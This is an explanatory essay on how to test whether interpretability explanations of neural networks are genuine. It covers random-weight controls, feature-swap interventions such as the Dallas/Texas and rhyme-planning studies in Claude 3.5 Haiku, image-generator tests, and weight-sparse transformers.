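In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks by testing interpretability methods on networks with randomly chosen weights.

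Many methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In earlier studies, heat maps of images still looked sensible after researchers randomised the network's weights, and sparse autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful in random networks. Probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, also worked on random networks. Causal methods have produced similar results. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in small random networks, and Sutter and colleagues aligned untrained language models with an algorithm.

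The proposed remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on B random versions of it, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely score as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The score can be a probe's accuracy, a circuit's faithfulness, or the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions.

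*The Dead Salmons* compares probes on a trained network with probes on random networks, using 100 random networks for each test. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random versions only in the middle layers.

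The third experiment probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. The representations of the place names already predicted much of this before the first layer (R² of about 0.45), and still did after passing through layers with random weights (R² of about 0.38). The trained model's later layers did significantly better, so they add some geographical information.

In the Dallas and Texas example, an activation in a middle layer may reveal the right state partly because the word "Dallas" already carries that information, even if the layers in between have not computed it. A comparison with random layers would distinguish what comes from the word from what the layers computed.

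A random network still has causes and effects, however. If one of its activations changes another, an arrow between them is correct, and the mistake is calling them "Texas" and "Austin". Random networks can therefore help detect steps whose meaning the analyst invented, but not omitted steps or a false chain, because there are no known steps to compare with. The approach is fairly easy to apply to large models, since some controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or rotating the activations, require no retraining and at most one extra run per input.

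Beating random networks also does not make an explanation unique. In an example from *The Dead Salmons*, A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit that keeps only A and fixes B at zero still gives the right output for every X, and so does one that keeps only B. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are equally small. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Once we add interventions of this kind, only the circuit with both A and B always gives the right answer.

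### Replacing Texas with California

In the Dallas experiments, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in a similar way, suppressing each group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model's answer was no longer a capital.

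They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Oakland and identified the active California features. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much stronger evidence than just any change in the answer, because damage to the network could have produced almost any word, while the two-step explanation predicted a particular one. The researchers also chose the groups of features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the result. The swap is good evidence that the intermediate step was not invented, and the effect of Dallas on Texas supports placing Dallas before Texas.

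The swap does not measure the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, though, because the shortcut could have contributed to the original answer and still been overridden by a large enough change towards California. Some replacements needed larger changes than others, especially when the new place was not a US state.

The two-step pattern has since appeared in other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where Arora and colleagues found it in neuron circuits. But Lindsey and colleagues selected the Dallas example from their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

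Tests over many prompts have had mixed results. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. They replaced activations in one prompt with those from a second prompt that had different letters and a different correct position. The model should then give the first prompt's letter at the second prompt's correct position if the activations represent position, or the second prompt's letter if they represent the letter. The test can therefore distinguish the earlier step from the later one.

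On easy science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search matched the prediction for position 84% of the time at the best layer, and for the letter 99% of the time. Addition fitted its proposed algorithm less well. For 17 + 25, replacing the carried 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Swaps like this gave the predicted answer at most 65% of the time in Llama and 44% in Gemma 2 2B, whichever method chose the activations to swap. These models may not carry digits the way people do at school. Haiku, for example, seems to estimate the total and work out the last digit in parallel.

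### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features representing the sound to rhyme with activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

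To test this, they suppressed the rabbit and habit features and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They made this change at a single token each time and measured the probability of different final words, which changed only when the token was the line break.

The position matters because the model processes the line break before it writes any of the second line. If it chose the rhyme only at the end, a change at the last few tokens should have had at least as much effect. The result also contradicted the researchers' expectations, so it is less likely that they interpreted the graph to fit an order they already had in mind.

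Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. The graph does not show which, so finding no plan in another poem would be weak evidence that the model improvised.

### Predicting changes to an image

The Dallas and rhyme tests included few controls to check whether changing any related features would have worked as well. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov tested this in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that starts from noise and removes it over four steps. They used attribution graphs to choose which features to change, then looked at the finished images.

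In ten of the experiments, people compared images made from the same random noise with and without the intervention. They did not know which was which, and they chose from answers fixed in advance. Five of these experiments had three judges, who mostly agreed.

One experiment used objects that the model tends to give a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked better than changing the same number of features that were only active at the same time, which more often destroyed the object. It also corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. The graphs therefore contained useful causal information beyond which features tend to appear together. The colour result held in a related model, FLUX.1[dev], and was in the same direction in a third, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

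Checking for effects in the finished image is a demanding test, because the graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks and the effects had to persist through the other 41. But the researchers usually changed the features at every position and every denoising step, so a success shows that the features as a group influence the image, but not that they act in the reported order.

The cases came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs. The researchers kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. This avoids bias from keeping only the successes, but the result still applies only to graphs that someone found promising. The many others may be less reliable.

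### Networks with simpler wiring

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This sparsity leaves each neuron with few connections, so researchers can trace the model's own units without training a substitute.

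The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen accuracy when everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

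The quotation-mark circuit has a clear order. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

A circuit for nested lists led to a more surprising prediction, that it should misclassify a long enough nested list as flat. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one in 10 averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no new open brackets, its average falls to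 0.05, below that of the flat list.

Gao and colleagues found that the full model failed to close long nested lists correctly, as the explanation predicted. This is strong evidence for the averaging step, because the mistake would be strange if the model counted brackets in the usual way. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests at least this part of the explanation applies to them too.

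Simpler wiring removes only some of the analyst's choices. There is no transcoder that could skip steps, and an arrow between units corresponds to an actual weight. However, the search for a circuit still depends on the required accuracy and on replacing activations with their averages. Gao and colleagues also merged a few units that seemed redundant and rescaled the result, but warned that this can hide a unit's other uses. Repeating the search with different replacements and comparing the circuits could show how much these choices matter.

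*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can individually explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in several circuits, so explaining what it does doesn't establish which steps it joins on a particular prompt.

This may not work for large models. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

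They therefore also tried training a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary model. Learned maps called bridges convert activations between the two models at each layer, and training includes runs that start in one model and finish in the other. Like the bridging loss for transcoders, this should make it harder for the sparse model to skip steps. The results are preliminary. The sparse model is also still a substitute, so its steps need the same tests in the original network as a transcoder's steps do.
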